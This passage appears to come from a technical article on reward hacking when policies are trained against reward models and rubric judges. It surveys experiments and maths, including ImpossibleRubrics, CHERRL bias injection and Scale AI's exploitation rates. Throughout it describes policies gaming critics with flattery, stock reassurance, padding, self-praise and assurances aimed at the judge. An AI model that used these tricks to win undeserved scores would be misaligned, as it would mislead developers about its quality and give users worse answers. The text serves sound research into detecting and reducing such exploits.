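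The errors carried over to the policy. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned one reward model on examples in the Contrast Instructions format, and the chatbot trained with it gave more useful answers than one trained with a standard reward model. These models were small by current standards, and larger ones probably do better, but the gap in the training data remains unless developers add mismatched responses, as Glaese and colleagues did for Sparrow.

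### Rubrics for questions that have no answer

A rubric judge's criteria can also have gaps, even though the judge doesn't learn from preference pairs. The criteria may require something no honest response can provide, or fail to penalise a serious mistake. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested for both problems with 169 tasks in which the evidence supplied can't support the answer the user demands.

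In one task, the user wants a single definite probability that ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19. The evidence includes no trials on preventing infection and only very uncertain results for hospital patients. In its rubric, Claude Sonnet treated the lack of trials as evidence of no effect and gave full marks on one criterion for answering "0.0%". An answer that gave this figure scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer that explained why the evidence didn't support a probability scored 36.

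Each test has four steps.

1. A language model reads the question and the evidence and writes a rubric. Its prompt doesn't mention that the question may be unanswerable.
2. Claude Opus 5 reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score as high as possible, whether or not it is honest.
3. Claude Haiku 4.5 uses the rubric to score this answer and a prepared honest one.
4. Claude Opus 5 checks the first answer against a certificate, which lists the claims that the evidence does and doesn't allow.

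The rubric fails if the dishonest answer scores at least as high as the honest one. On the 150 tasks in the main comparison, failure rates for rubrics from eleven models ranged from 8 per cent (Claude Opus 5) to 26 per cent (GPT-5.4-mini). On 45 tasks selected because at least two of three reference models had already failed on them, the rates ranged from 36 to 98 per cent. Rubrics written directly from the certificates never failed on those 45 tasks. This is partly because the final check uses the same certificates, but it suggests that better criteria were possible.

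On the hard tasks, a generic rubric that rewarded decisive answers and penalised hedging failed 64 per cent of the time, and seven of the eleven models did no better. Qin and colleagues suggest that an attacker can learn from detailed criteria exactly which unsupported claim to make. Adding an instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the failure rate for all three models tested, but it remained between 22 and 49 per cent.

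The failure rates depend heavily on which model does the final check. With the same rubrics, answers and scores, the failure rate on the 45 hard tasks was 33 per cent when Opus 5 checked the answers, 76 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol and 67 per cent with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The attacker also had instructions to put the score above honesty, which an ordinary policy doesn't have. In a smaller test, a model that never saw the rubric wrote five answers to each of 18 hard tasks, and the rubric's scores determined which one to keep. In all 13 tasks with at least one honest answer, the selected answer was honest. A rubric can therefore be good enough to choose among a few ordinary answers and still have errors that a persistent search will find. The experiment included no training, so it doesn't show how quickly a policy would find them.

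### Responses the policy hasn't written yet

A critic's test results only apply to the kinds of responses in the test. In the example of the 1,000 dangerous requests, the critic scores perfectly when it compares refusals with instructions. Once the policy has stopped giving instructions, the critic has to compare refusals with each other, and it gives them all 5 points.

Anthropic measured a milder version of this in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant*. Its final reward model for helpfulness agreed with people on 74 per cent of comparisons between responses from early models. Agreement fell to 70 per cent when each response was the highest-scoring of several attempts, and to 67 per cent when the responses came from models already trained with reinforcement learning. The reward model had trained on all three kinds of data, so a lack of examples can't be the whole explanation. Good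 responses are also harder to rank because the differences between them are smaller.

A controlled experiment suggests that the choice of examples also matters. Anthropic trained one reward model on about 44,000 comparisons from early models, and another on the same number drawn equally from all three sources. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the second reward model. The experiment covered only helpfulness, but the mismatch was larger for harmlessness. The policy's harmlessness scores had risen to the top of the range in the comparison data, where the reward model had few training examples.

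## Why optimisation finds the critic's errors

A critic can misjudge a kind of response that appears once in a hundred samples and still look accurate in tests. Training the policy on the critic's scores makes high-scoring responses more common, including those whose scores are too high, so an error that was rare in tests can come to affect most of what the policy writes.

### Quality, bias and noise

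Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a judge's score as the sum of three parts:

$$r(x,y)=q(x,y)+b(x,y)+\varepsilon$$

The intended quality q is what the developers want to measure, such as compliance with the principles. The bias b is an error that recurs whenever a response has a certain feature, such as 0.2 extra points for flattery. The noise ε is random error. A response can score highly because it is good, because it has a feature that the critic overrates, or by luck, so choosing high-scoring responses selects for all three.

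Noise tends to cancel out over the many thousands of responses in a training run, as random errors do across many labellers. But every flattering answer earns the extra 0.2, so training steadily makes flattery more common.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the simplest case, in which quality and the total error e are independent and normally distributed. The average quality of responses with a given score is then

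$$\mathbb{E}[q\mid r]=\mathbb{E}[q]+\big(r-\mathbb{E}[r]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

If quality has a variance of 4 and the critic's error has a variance of 1, a response that scores 5 points above average is typically 4 points better than average. The score overstates the improvement, but higher-scoring responses are still better on average. Under these assumptions, more optimisation never makes the policy worse. Since real policies do get worse, at least one of the assumptions must fail in practice.

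### Keeping the best of n responses

Optimisation can lower quality if the highest scores go to bad responses. Suppose half of a policy's responses comply with a principle and score 1. Another 49 per cent are violations that the critic catches and scores 0. The last 1 per cent are exploits, which are violations that the critic overrates and scores 1.2.

The simplest way to optimise against this critic is best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n responses, as in Sparrow's reranking. The kept response is compliant if the n samples include no exploit and aren't all violations that the critic catches, which has a probability of 0.99ⁿ − 0.49ⁿ.

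| Responses sampled (n) | Compliant (%) | Exploits (%) | Average critic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 90 | 4 | 0.95 |
| 16 | 85 | 15 | 1.03 |
| 64 | 53 | 47 | 1.09 |
| 256 | 8 | 92 | 1.18 |

Compliance peaks at about 93 per cent when n is 6. Up to that point, sampling more responses mainly replaces caught violations with compliant responses. After that, almost no caught violations remain, and extra samples mainly give the program more chances to find an exploit. The critic's score rises throughout, so a developer who looks only at the score would see no reason to stop.

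This critic would pass most tests. Its scores correlate at 0.97 with true compliance across the policy's original responses. The correlation is high because exploits are rare in those responses, but they become common among the responses that best-of-n sampling selects.

### The same critic with a KL penalty

The training objective with a KL penalty has a known optimum. It multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1:

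$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

In the example, the ratio of exploits to compliant responses starts at 0.02, and exploits score 0.2 points higher. At the optimum, the ratio is therefore 0.02 · exp(0.2/β).

| Penalty strength (β) | Exploits per compliant response | Compliant (%) | Average critic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 72 | 0.74 |
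| 0.2 | 0.05 | 94 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 87 | 1.03 |
| 0.05 | 1.09 | 48 | 1.10 |
| 0.025 | 60 | 2 | 1.20 |

The best penalty is somewhere between one so strong that many of the original violations remain and one so weak that exploits dominate. Finding it requires a measure of true compliance, which the critic can't provide.

Making an exploit rarer gives only limited protection. If exploits made up 1 in 10,000 responses instead of 1 in 100, best-of-n sampling would need about a hundred times as many samples to find them as often. With the KL penalty, the value of β at which exploits overtake compliant responses would fall only from 0.051 to 0.023.

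Real training moves towards this optimum gradually and may never reach it. A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several responses to the same prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more probable. At the start of the example, the average is 0.51, so compliant responses and exploits both score well above it and become more common. Once the caught violations have nearly disappeared, the average is about 1, and only the exploits still score clearly above it. In its standard form, GRPO also divides each response's difference from the average by the spread of scores in the group, so a gap of 0.2 between otherwise equal responses can then have as much influence as a gap of 1 did earlier.

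### Gao and colleagues' measurements

The invented example shows the same pattern Gao and colleagues found in real models. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller proxy models on 90,000 of those pairs, optimised policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model. As optimisation continued, the gold score rose and then fell. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

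Two formulas fitted the gold score R, one for best-of-n sampling and one for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, whose gold score is 0. The constants a and b (α and β in the paper) differ between methods. Roughly, a sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and b sets how strongly further optimisation lowers it.

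For best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b). For example, if a = 1 and b = 0.25, it peaks at d = 2 (a KL divergence of 4) and returns to its starting level at d = 4 (a KL divergence of 16). For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). The gold score formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues don't expect it to hold very near the starting policy.

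They think b mostly reflects the proxy's mistakes on responses unlike its training data, such as answers so long that extra length no longer helps. In the normal-distribution example, which involves no such mistakes, the gold score only rises more slowly than the proxy score, and this affects a.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. The KL divergence for this method is log n − (n−1)/n, so the extension raised the maximum divergence from about 6 to about 10.

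The experiments also varied the models and the data.

- Larger proxy models had smaller values of b, so the gold score fell less. The change was smooth enough to predict the peak score for a proxy of a given size.
- With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than guessing. In one check, training four times on the same data didn't improve the gold score, but four times as much data improved it substantially.
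- A policy with 6 billion weights gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also similar.

In the reinforcement learning runs, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, however strong the KL penalty was. A stronger penalty stopped this movement sooner, much as ending the run early would have. At the same distance, runs with a penalty reached higher proxy scores but no higher gold scores. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

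They also used the formula to predict the effect of repeatedly training a new proxy on fresh labels. If a and b stay the same in every round and the rounds' distances add up to d, dividing a run into k rounds raises the final gold score by b · d · log k. They didn't test this prediction.

The gold model limits what these results can show. It defines the right answer, so the experiments leave out human labellers' errors. A proxy and a gold model may also have more in common than a reward model and a person do. Gao and colleagues consider their policies too weak to manipulate the critic deliberately, and caution that the formulas may not hold for policies that can.

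### What later work confirmed and corrected

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences in place of a gold score. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic curve in d, which has the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The results therefore support the general pattern and the use of d more strongly than they support the logarithm.

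KL divergence is a less reliable warning sign than the neat curves might suggest. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting policy than best-of-n sampling does for a similar gain, so the same divergence can mean very different amounts of optimisation. Some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting either score, while small, well-targeted changes can alter its behaviour a lot. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) found differences even within a single method, which encourages varied output instead of penalising distance from the starting model. At similar divergences, a model with 2.8 billion weights had badly over-optimised its reward, while models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion showed no immediate collapse.

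Gao and colleagues found no clear formula for the effect of more training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat responses as independent draws from a normal distribution of quality with standard deviation σ, and optimisation as an attempt to pick a good one using limited information. If the policy may move a KL distance of at most K, and the critic's training data contains M comparisons, the average gain in quality can't exceed

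$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here p is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit from K explains why gains grow roughly with d. When n is large, the best of n normal draws is about σ√(2 log n) above average, and the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is close to log n, so the gain is roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence.

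Extra data helps slowly because the distance worth allowing grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Doubling the distance requires roughly squaring that number, for example from 1,000 to a million. Beyond that distance, the policy keeps changing, but the data provides no more information about quality. This explains why the gains level off, but not why quality falls. For quality to fall, the critic must be wrong about the responses it scores highest.

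To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion weights and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) fitted the peak gold score with an R² of 0.992 (a perfect fit would be 1), compared with 0.571 for a straight line in M. But log M without the square root fitted almost as well, at 0.990, and slightly better when the labels for that proxy were noisy. The finding that returns diminish sharply is therefore more secure than the exact formula. The formula also still needs testing in full reinforcement learning runs, because they selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy and didn't train a new one.

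### When a KL penalty limits the damage

A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, and sometimes that also limits how much worse it can get. If quality is a compliance rate, Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits the change in that rate to √(KL/2). At a divergence of 0.02, compliance can fall by at most 10 percentage points. At a divergence of 2, the limit is 100 points, so compliance could fall by any amount. In the invented example, the optimum with β at 0.05 has a divergence of about 2.

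A critic whose scores have no upper limit creates another problem. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the penalty's effect depends on how quickly extreme scores become rare. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal or exponential, the probability of an extreme score falls at least exponentially. In a heavy-tailed distribution it falls more slowly, so enormous scores are unusual but not vanishingly rare.

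Suppose training raises the probability of a score above t to 1/t. This raises the average score by at least about one point, however large t is. The table gives the KL divergence this requires when the starting probability is 1/t³ (heavy-tailed) and when it is e⁻ᵗ (light-tailed).

| Score threshold (t) | Probability after training | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 0.67 |
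| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 1.00 |

With the heavy tail, the same gain in average reward requires less and less KL divergence as the threshold rises, so a KL penalty of any strength eventually becomes negligible. The resulting policy behaves almost exactly like the starting model but very occasionally writes a response with an enormous score. Kwa and colleagues prove that such a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward while being no better in quality than the starting model. They call this catastrophic Goodhart.

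Kwa and colleagues prove a much more favourable result for errors with light tails. If the errors are also independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can make average quality arbitrarily high. But independence is a strong condition, and they think real critics violate it.

In one example, the critic's errors average zero at every level of quality. Quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Responses within one standard deviation of average quality get random errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all others are scored exactly right. Among responses with extremely high scores, the average quality approaches that of an unselected response. This happens because an extremely high score requires either equally exceptional quality or a large error on a mediocre response, and the large errors are more common.

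Open reward models have so far looked light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues examined two, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion weights, using random text and text from a Llama chat model. Most of the score distributions looked close to normal, though one set of random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text with an unusually high score from the larger model. The best text they found was so improbable that producing it 1 per cent of the time would require about 13 units of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. They searched only a tiny part of the possible text, and they measured the scores rather than the errors in them.

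If reward models are light-tailed, heavy tails probably don't explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect that responses that exploit the critic also tend to be worse. This is true in the invented example, where compliance collapses because every overrated response is a violation. No score there exceeds 1.2, so a heavy tail can't be the cause. A rubric judge whose reward stays between 0 and 1 is also safe from catastrophic Goodhart, but it can still reward exploits.

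A different penalty could handle rare, extreme responses better. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume only that the proxy correlates with the true reward on the starting policy's behaviour. They define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and ending up with a lower true reward than the starting policy had. By this definition, the invented example counts as reward hacking only when compliance falls below 50 per cent.

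Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward when the penalty uses chi-squared divergence instead of KL divergence. A weaker penalty is enough when the correlation is stronger. Chi-squared divergence averages the squares of the probability ratios, so it rises sharply when a very rare response becomes much more common. In the heavy-tailed example, raising t from 100 to 10,000 lowers the KL divergence from 0.08 to 0.002 but raises the chi-squared divergence from about 100 to about 10,000.

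### CHERRL: adding a known bias to a judge

With an ordinary judge, researchers can't observe the bias directly, and several biases may act at once. Wang, Hao and colleagues built the Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL (CHERRL) to avoid both problems. One judge scores each response against the rubric. A second judge checks for a feature that the researchers chose, and a program adds a bonus if the feature is present:

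$$r_{\text{proxy}}=r_{\text{clean}}+\alpha\,b,\qquad b\in\{0,1\}$$

In the main experiments α is 0.5, so using the feature earns half a point. The policy trains on the total, while the researchers track the clean reward separately. The clean reward also comes from a language model, so it can have its own biases. Two of the researchers scored responses from 24 training checkpoints by hand, and their scores differed from the clean judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

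The researchers used GRPO to train the policy, a small open model called Qwen3-4B, and used Qwen3.5-27B for both judges. They tested four biases on each of two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions. The biases were towards particular words, a set format, a warm tone and self-praise. Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight settings.

They dated its onset from two signs, a growing gap between the two rewards and frequent use of the feature in high-scoring responses. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds for these signs and took the most common result.

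| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Onset (training step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Warm or reassuring closing | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Closings such as "feel free" | 91 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Words such as "empower" | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part structure | 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio compares the odds of the feature appearing in good responses with its odds in the others during the first 60 steps, before any hacking began. A ratio above 1 means that the feature is more common in good responses. Suppose 20 per cent of good responses praise themselves, compared with 30 per cent of the others. The odds are 0.25 and 0.43, so the ratio is 0.58.

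Features with higher ratios generally took over sooner, and within each dataset they did so in exact order of ratio. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that when a feature accompanies good answers, training reinforces it along with them. Self-praise was more common in worse answers, so learning the task discouraged it at first.

Six runs are few, however, and the pattern is less clear when α changes. The researchers repeated two of the runs with α at 0.3 and 1.0, and report that the relationship still holds. But at both values, the "feel free" closing had a lower odds ratio than the three-part structure and still appeared much earlier. With α at 0.3, the closing had a ratio of 0.79 and appeared at step 133, while the structure had a ratio of 0.88 and appeared at step 316. The odds ratio may be more useful for comparing features within one dataset than across datasets. The larger bonus at α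 = 1.0 did bring both onsets forward, to step 70 for the closing and step 262 for the structure.

After onset, features seemed to spread faster when the policy could produce them more easily. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B directly for each feature, it produced the chosen words every time, the tone 99 per cent of the time, self-praise 95 per cent and the format 66 per cent. The format also spread most slowly. It took about 140 steps to go from 20 to 30 per cent of responses at all three values of α, while the "feel free" closing went from 20 to 60 per cent in 18 to 29 steps.

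No hacking appeared for tone on VerInstruct or for format on HealthBench. Wang, Hao and colleagues think the policy produced these features too rarely in those settings for training to find the bonus, and that much longer training might change the result. A training algorithm can only reinforce responses that the policy actually samples. If a feature appears once in 100,000 responses and each step uses 512, it will appear about once every 195 steps. The policy with the highest possible reward would still use the feature, so a short run without hacking doesn't prove that the critic is sound.

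The hacked policies also did worse on separate tests of the skill they were supposed to learn (IFBench for instruction following and HealthBench for medical answers).

| Policy | IFBench score after VerInstruct training | HealthBench score after HealthBench training |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Trained without added bias | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Particular words rewarded | 27.3 | 44.4 |
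| Self-praise rewarded | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| Format rewarded | 27.3 | No hacking |
| Warm tone rewarded | No hacking | 43.2 |

Self-praise took the longest to appear and did the most damage on both tests. On HealthBench, the policies rewarded for particular words or a warm tone still finished slightly above their starting scores, but they missed most of the improvement that training without the added bias produced. The paper gives no margins of error for these scores, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

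Results were less consistent on Arena-Hard, a more general test in which a language model compares answers to varied requests. The VerInstruct policy rewarded for self-praise scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the policy trained without added bias. The researchers suspect that some of the exploits also raise the scores that the grading model gives.

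## What exploitation has looked like in training runs

### Stock reassurance in Constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues saw reward hacking in their own policies in 2022. Overtrained policies could be too harsh towards users who asked harmful questions, or add stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers to those questions. One response to a question about whether white people are superior to other races called the idea false and deeply harmful, then added that it was normal to wonder, that the user was worthy exactly as they were, and that the assistant was there to listen.

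The paper doesn't report how often this behaviour occurred or explain why the critic scored it highly, but the principles behind the labels suggest a reason. Five of the sixteen favour a polite, friendly or cordial manner, and another favours the response that sounds more like Martin Luther King Jr. or Mahatma Gandhi. If two responses reject the racist claim equally firmly and only one ends with a kind sentence, those principles favour that one. None of the sixteen covers whether the kindness suits the question. The labelling model also compared only one pair at a time, so it couldn't detect the same sentence recurring across many answers.

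The harshness may have a similar cause. Several principles ask for the more ethical or moral response, and condemning the user more strongly is an easy way to sound more moral. But three of the published principles warn against sounding preachy, accusatory or condescending, and Bai and colleagues had rewritten some of them to discourage this.

Reassurance is sometimes the right response. When a user asked how to save a relationship with a violent husband, one of the paper's policies replied that the user deserved love and respect. When asked "Can you trust Asians?", the same policy called the implied stereotypes incredibly offensive, suggested therapy and promised support. A reward model that learns to reward comfort from prompts like the first can easily overrate it on prompts where it makes no sense.

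The policy also had a head start, because it had already learned to imitate rewrites of bad answers, and one of the rewriting instructions asked for what a caring "friend or therapist" would say. This fits a result in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026), which studied judges of maths answers. There, the policy first exploited the flaw with the highest product of two rates: how often the starting policy produced it and how often the judge accepted it. In their survey, Wang and colleagues list "politeness inflation" with verbosity and flattery as exploits of surface features, which they consider the most common form of reward hacking.

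### Measuring exploitation with a panel of judges

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI tried to measure how much of a policy's reward comes from the critic's mistakes. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric from RubricHub, a collection of automatically generated rubrics.

The researchers trained one policy in each field with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. The four runs otherwise used the same settings. To check the judges, they gave the same responses and rubrics to a panel of three more capable models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The panel's verdicts never affected training.

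The exploitation rate concerns only what the policy has just learned. At each checkpoint, 25 training steps after the last, the researchers collect the criteria that the training judge now credits but didn't credit at the previous checkpoint. They then calculate what share of these new credits the whole panel rejects:

$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

Here w is a criterion's weight. N is 1 if the credit is new and 0 otherwise, and J is 1 if all three panel models reject the criterion and 0 otherwise. The table applies this to an invented response about chest pain.

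| Criterion | Weight | Credited at last checkpoint | Credited now | Panel models that accept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to seek emergency care | 5 | No | Yes | 3 |
| Names the likely cause | 3 | No | Yes | 0 |
| Uses plain language | 2 | No | Yes | 1 |
| Lists warning signs | 4 | Yes | Yes | 0 |

The new credits have a total weight of 10. Only the credit for naming the likely cause, which has a weight of 3, counts as incorrect, so the exploitation rate is 3/10, or 30 per cent. The plain-language credit doesn't count as incorrect because one panel model accepts it. The credit for warning signs also looks wrong, but it isn't counted because it isn't new. Mahmoud and colleagues treat the rate as a lower bound because a single panel model's acceptance is enough to clear a credit.

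Before training, the weak judge wrongly gave credit in about 10 per cent of its medical verdicts and 20 per cent of its science verdicts. The strong judge did so in about 5 per cent of its verdicts in each field. The next table shows the exploitation rates during training, measured on 300 test prompts in each field.

| Exploitation rate (%) | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 39, rising to 65 | 15–21, no upward trend |
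| Science | 63, rising to 75 | 19–28, no upward trend |

The exploitation rates count only the criteria that a judge newly credits, which makes them much higher than the judges' error rates. If a judge newly credits 10 criteria out of 100 and the panel rejects 4 of those 10, only 4 per cent of the judge's verdicts are wrong, but 40 per cent of its new credits are.

With the weak judge, about two thirds of the new credit in the medical run eventually came from criteria that the whole panel rejected. The policy may have become better at writing text that misleads the judge, or it may have run out of real improvements, so that errors made up more of the new credit. Credit that the judge withdraws and later restores also counts as new, which would raise the rate late in a run. We can't tell these explanations apart from the rate alone.

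Using a larger policy didn't reduce exploitation. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-judge medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion weights. These larger policies earned higher scores from the panel, but their exploitation rates also started near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 points.

### When the policy actually got worse

A high exploitation rate doesn't by itself prove reward hacking, since a policy can improve while also collecting undeserved credit. Early training helped a lot in the medical run with the weak judge, where the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250. The score then levelled off and was 0.36 at step 450.

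HealthBench, whose physician-written rubrics were not used in training, shows the later decline more clearly. With the weak judge, the HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. With the strong judge, it reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at step 450. The weak judge's own score was highest at or near the end of the run, so it gave the developers no reason to stop. Another measure, computed from the policy's own probabilities, did peak partway through the run.

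These findings all depend on the panel's accuracy, and Mahmoud and colleagues say the panel isn't ground truth. They compared each model with medical and science experts on about 3,200 labels per field, using macro-F1, which weights passes and failures equally and reaches 100 for perfect agreement. The panel models scored between 79.4 and 81.3, within the range of agreement between human graders on similar tests. The weak judge scored 76.3 on medicine and 74.5 on science.

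The strong judge scored 80.2 and 80.1, about the same as the panel. So the training judge may have been right about some of the 15 to 28 per cent of new credits that the panel rejected. The difference between the weak and strong judges is more certain, although the experts had labelled older models' responses using other rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained only one policy in each setting, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between runs.

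### How the judges gave undeserved credit

Across the four runs, the researchers found 53,447 incorrect credits. For each one, GPT-5.4 wrote a sentence explaining why the judge had been wrong, and a smaller model sorted the sentences into three main types. The examples below are invented, though the criterion about pregnancy is close to one in the data.

| Failure | Share (%) | The criterion requires | The judge gives credit for |
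|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a compound criterion | 36.0 | Naming a drug and explaining why it suits the patient | Naming the drug |
| Implicit content taken as explicit | 34.6 | Stating that the patient must not drive after the procedure | Advice to rest at home that day |
| Imprecise matching | 29.4 | Stating that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy | A remark that pregnancy changes the blood |

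The judges' most common error, at 32.9 per cent of the total, was to give credit when a response met only half of a two-part criterion. They already had instructions to give credit only if every part of a criterion was met, so repeating that instruction more forcefully seems unlikely to fix the problem.

The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the three types appeared in nearly the same proportions for both judges, and these proportions barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors reflect general limits of grading with rubrics rather than one model's blind spots. That is plausible, but a single model described all the failures and was told to mention only their logical structure, which could have made the two judges' errors look more alike.

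These policies produced more and more text that nearly met the criteria, rather than one recognisable pattern like the reassurance in Constitutional AI's responses. A developer reading a sample might notice nothing odd.

### Higher rubric scores for worse answers

A judge can also apply a rubric correctly and still reward a worse answer if the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues checked for this on 500 prompts by comparing the original model's answers with those of the final policy from the medical run that used the strong judge. The three panel models judged each pair of answers twice, once with the rubric and once without it.

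The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent when it didn't. The same models judged both times, so a more accurate judge of the rubric wouldn't have helped. The ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the trained policy lost to the original.

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
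|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The researchers base their explanation on what the rubrics reward. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, 90.2 per cent of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a kind of formatting, and only 8.6 per cent was for being correct or leaving something out. Listing the facts a good answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways an answer could be misleading or bloated. The policy could therefore raise its score by adding material, and it lost little if some of it was wrong.

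The policy's behaviour fits that account. Its average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The share of "include this" criteria it met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of correctness and omission criteria it met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. When the researchers followed the same prompts through training, answers that met more of the "include this" criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53). Meeting the other criteria had no such link with length.

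These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues don't claim to have shown the cause. They leave to future work a direct test, which would involve retraining the policy with more weight on errors and padding. Answers that met more of the "include this" criteria contained more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the proportion of claims that were false was almost unrelated to meeting them (−0.01). The extra errors may therefore have come mainly from making more claims, with each claim about as reliable as before.

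The "rubric-free" comparison in effect used a different rubric, one that penalised padding and counted mistakes. The judges had instructions to score factual correctness by the number of errors, with five or more false claims earning the lowest score, and to rate a long list with several mistakes below a shorter answer that was fully accurate. Two answers with the same proportion of errors would therefore get different scores if one was three times as long. The instructions are defensible, since a patient may well be better off with the shorter answer.

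The two ways of judging disagreed much less on HealthBench, where correctness and omissions make up 22.5 per cent of the weight. Excluding ties, the trained policy was preferred with the rubric but rejected without it on 33 per cent of HealthBench prompts, compared with 70 per cent of the original set. The overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. These results fit the explanation that missing penalties were the problem, but HealthBench also differs in other ways, including who wrote its rubrics.

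A better judge still reduced the fall in overall quality, which was more than twice as large with the weak judge in medicine and about five times as large in science. Even so, the trained policy's highest win rate against the original model was only 37.6 per cent, in the science run with the strong judge.

### Answers that vouch for themselves

Some exploits consist of text meant more for the judge than for the user. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models at Meta to follow complicated instructions, with a language model checking each instruction separately. Early in training, they noticed the models adding text unrelated to the task, including long evaluations of their own answers and assurances that they had followed all the instructions.

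An assurance like this is easy to produce and works for any prompt. It also states the conclusion the judge has to reach, so a judge that takes an answer's claims at face value may accept it as evidence. Wang and colleagues deliberately rewarded self-praise, among other features, in their CHERRL experiments, but He and colleagues saw it without adding such a bonus.

They don't report how often this happened. They added criteria that penalised such self-evaluation, and their method eventually improved Llama 4 Maverick, a large open model from Meta, by 6.7 percentage points on a benchmark with human-written rubrics. They could therefore correct the fault during development, at least once they had seen it. If a judge of behaviour had the same weakness, a policy could gain by describing its own refusal as respectful and harmless.

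### Legal answers without a verdict

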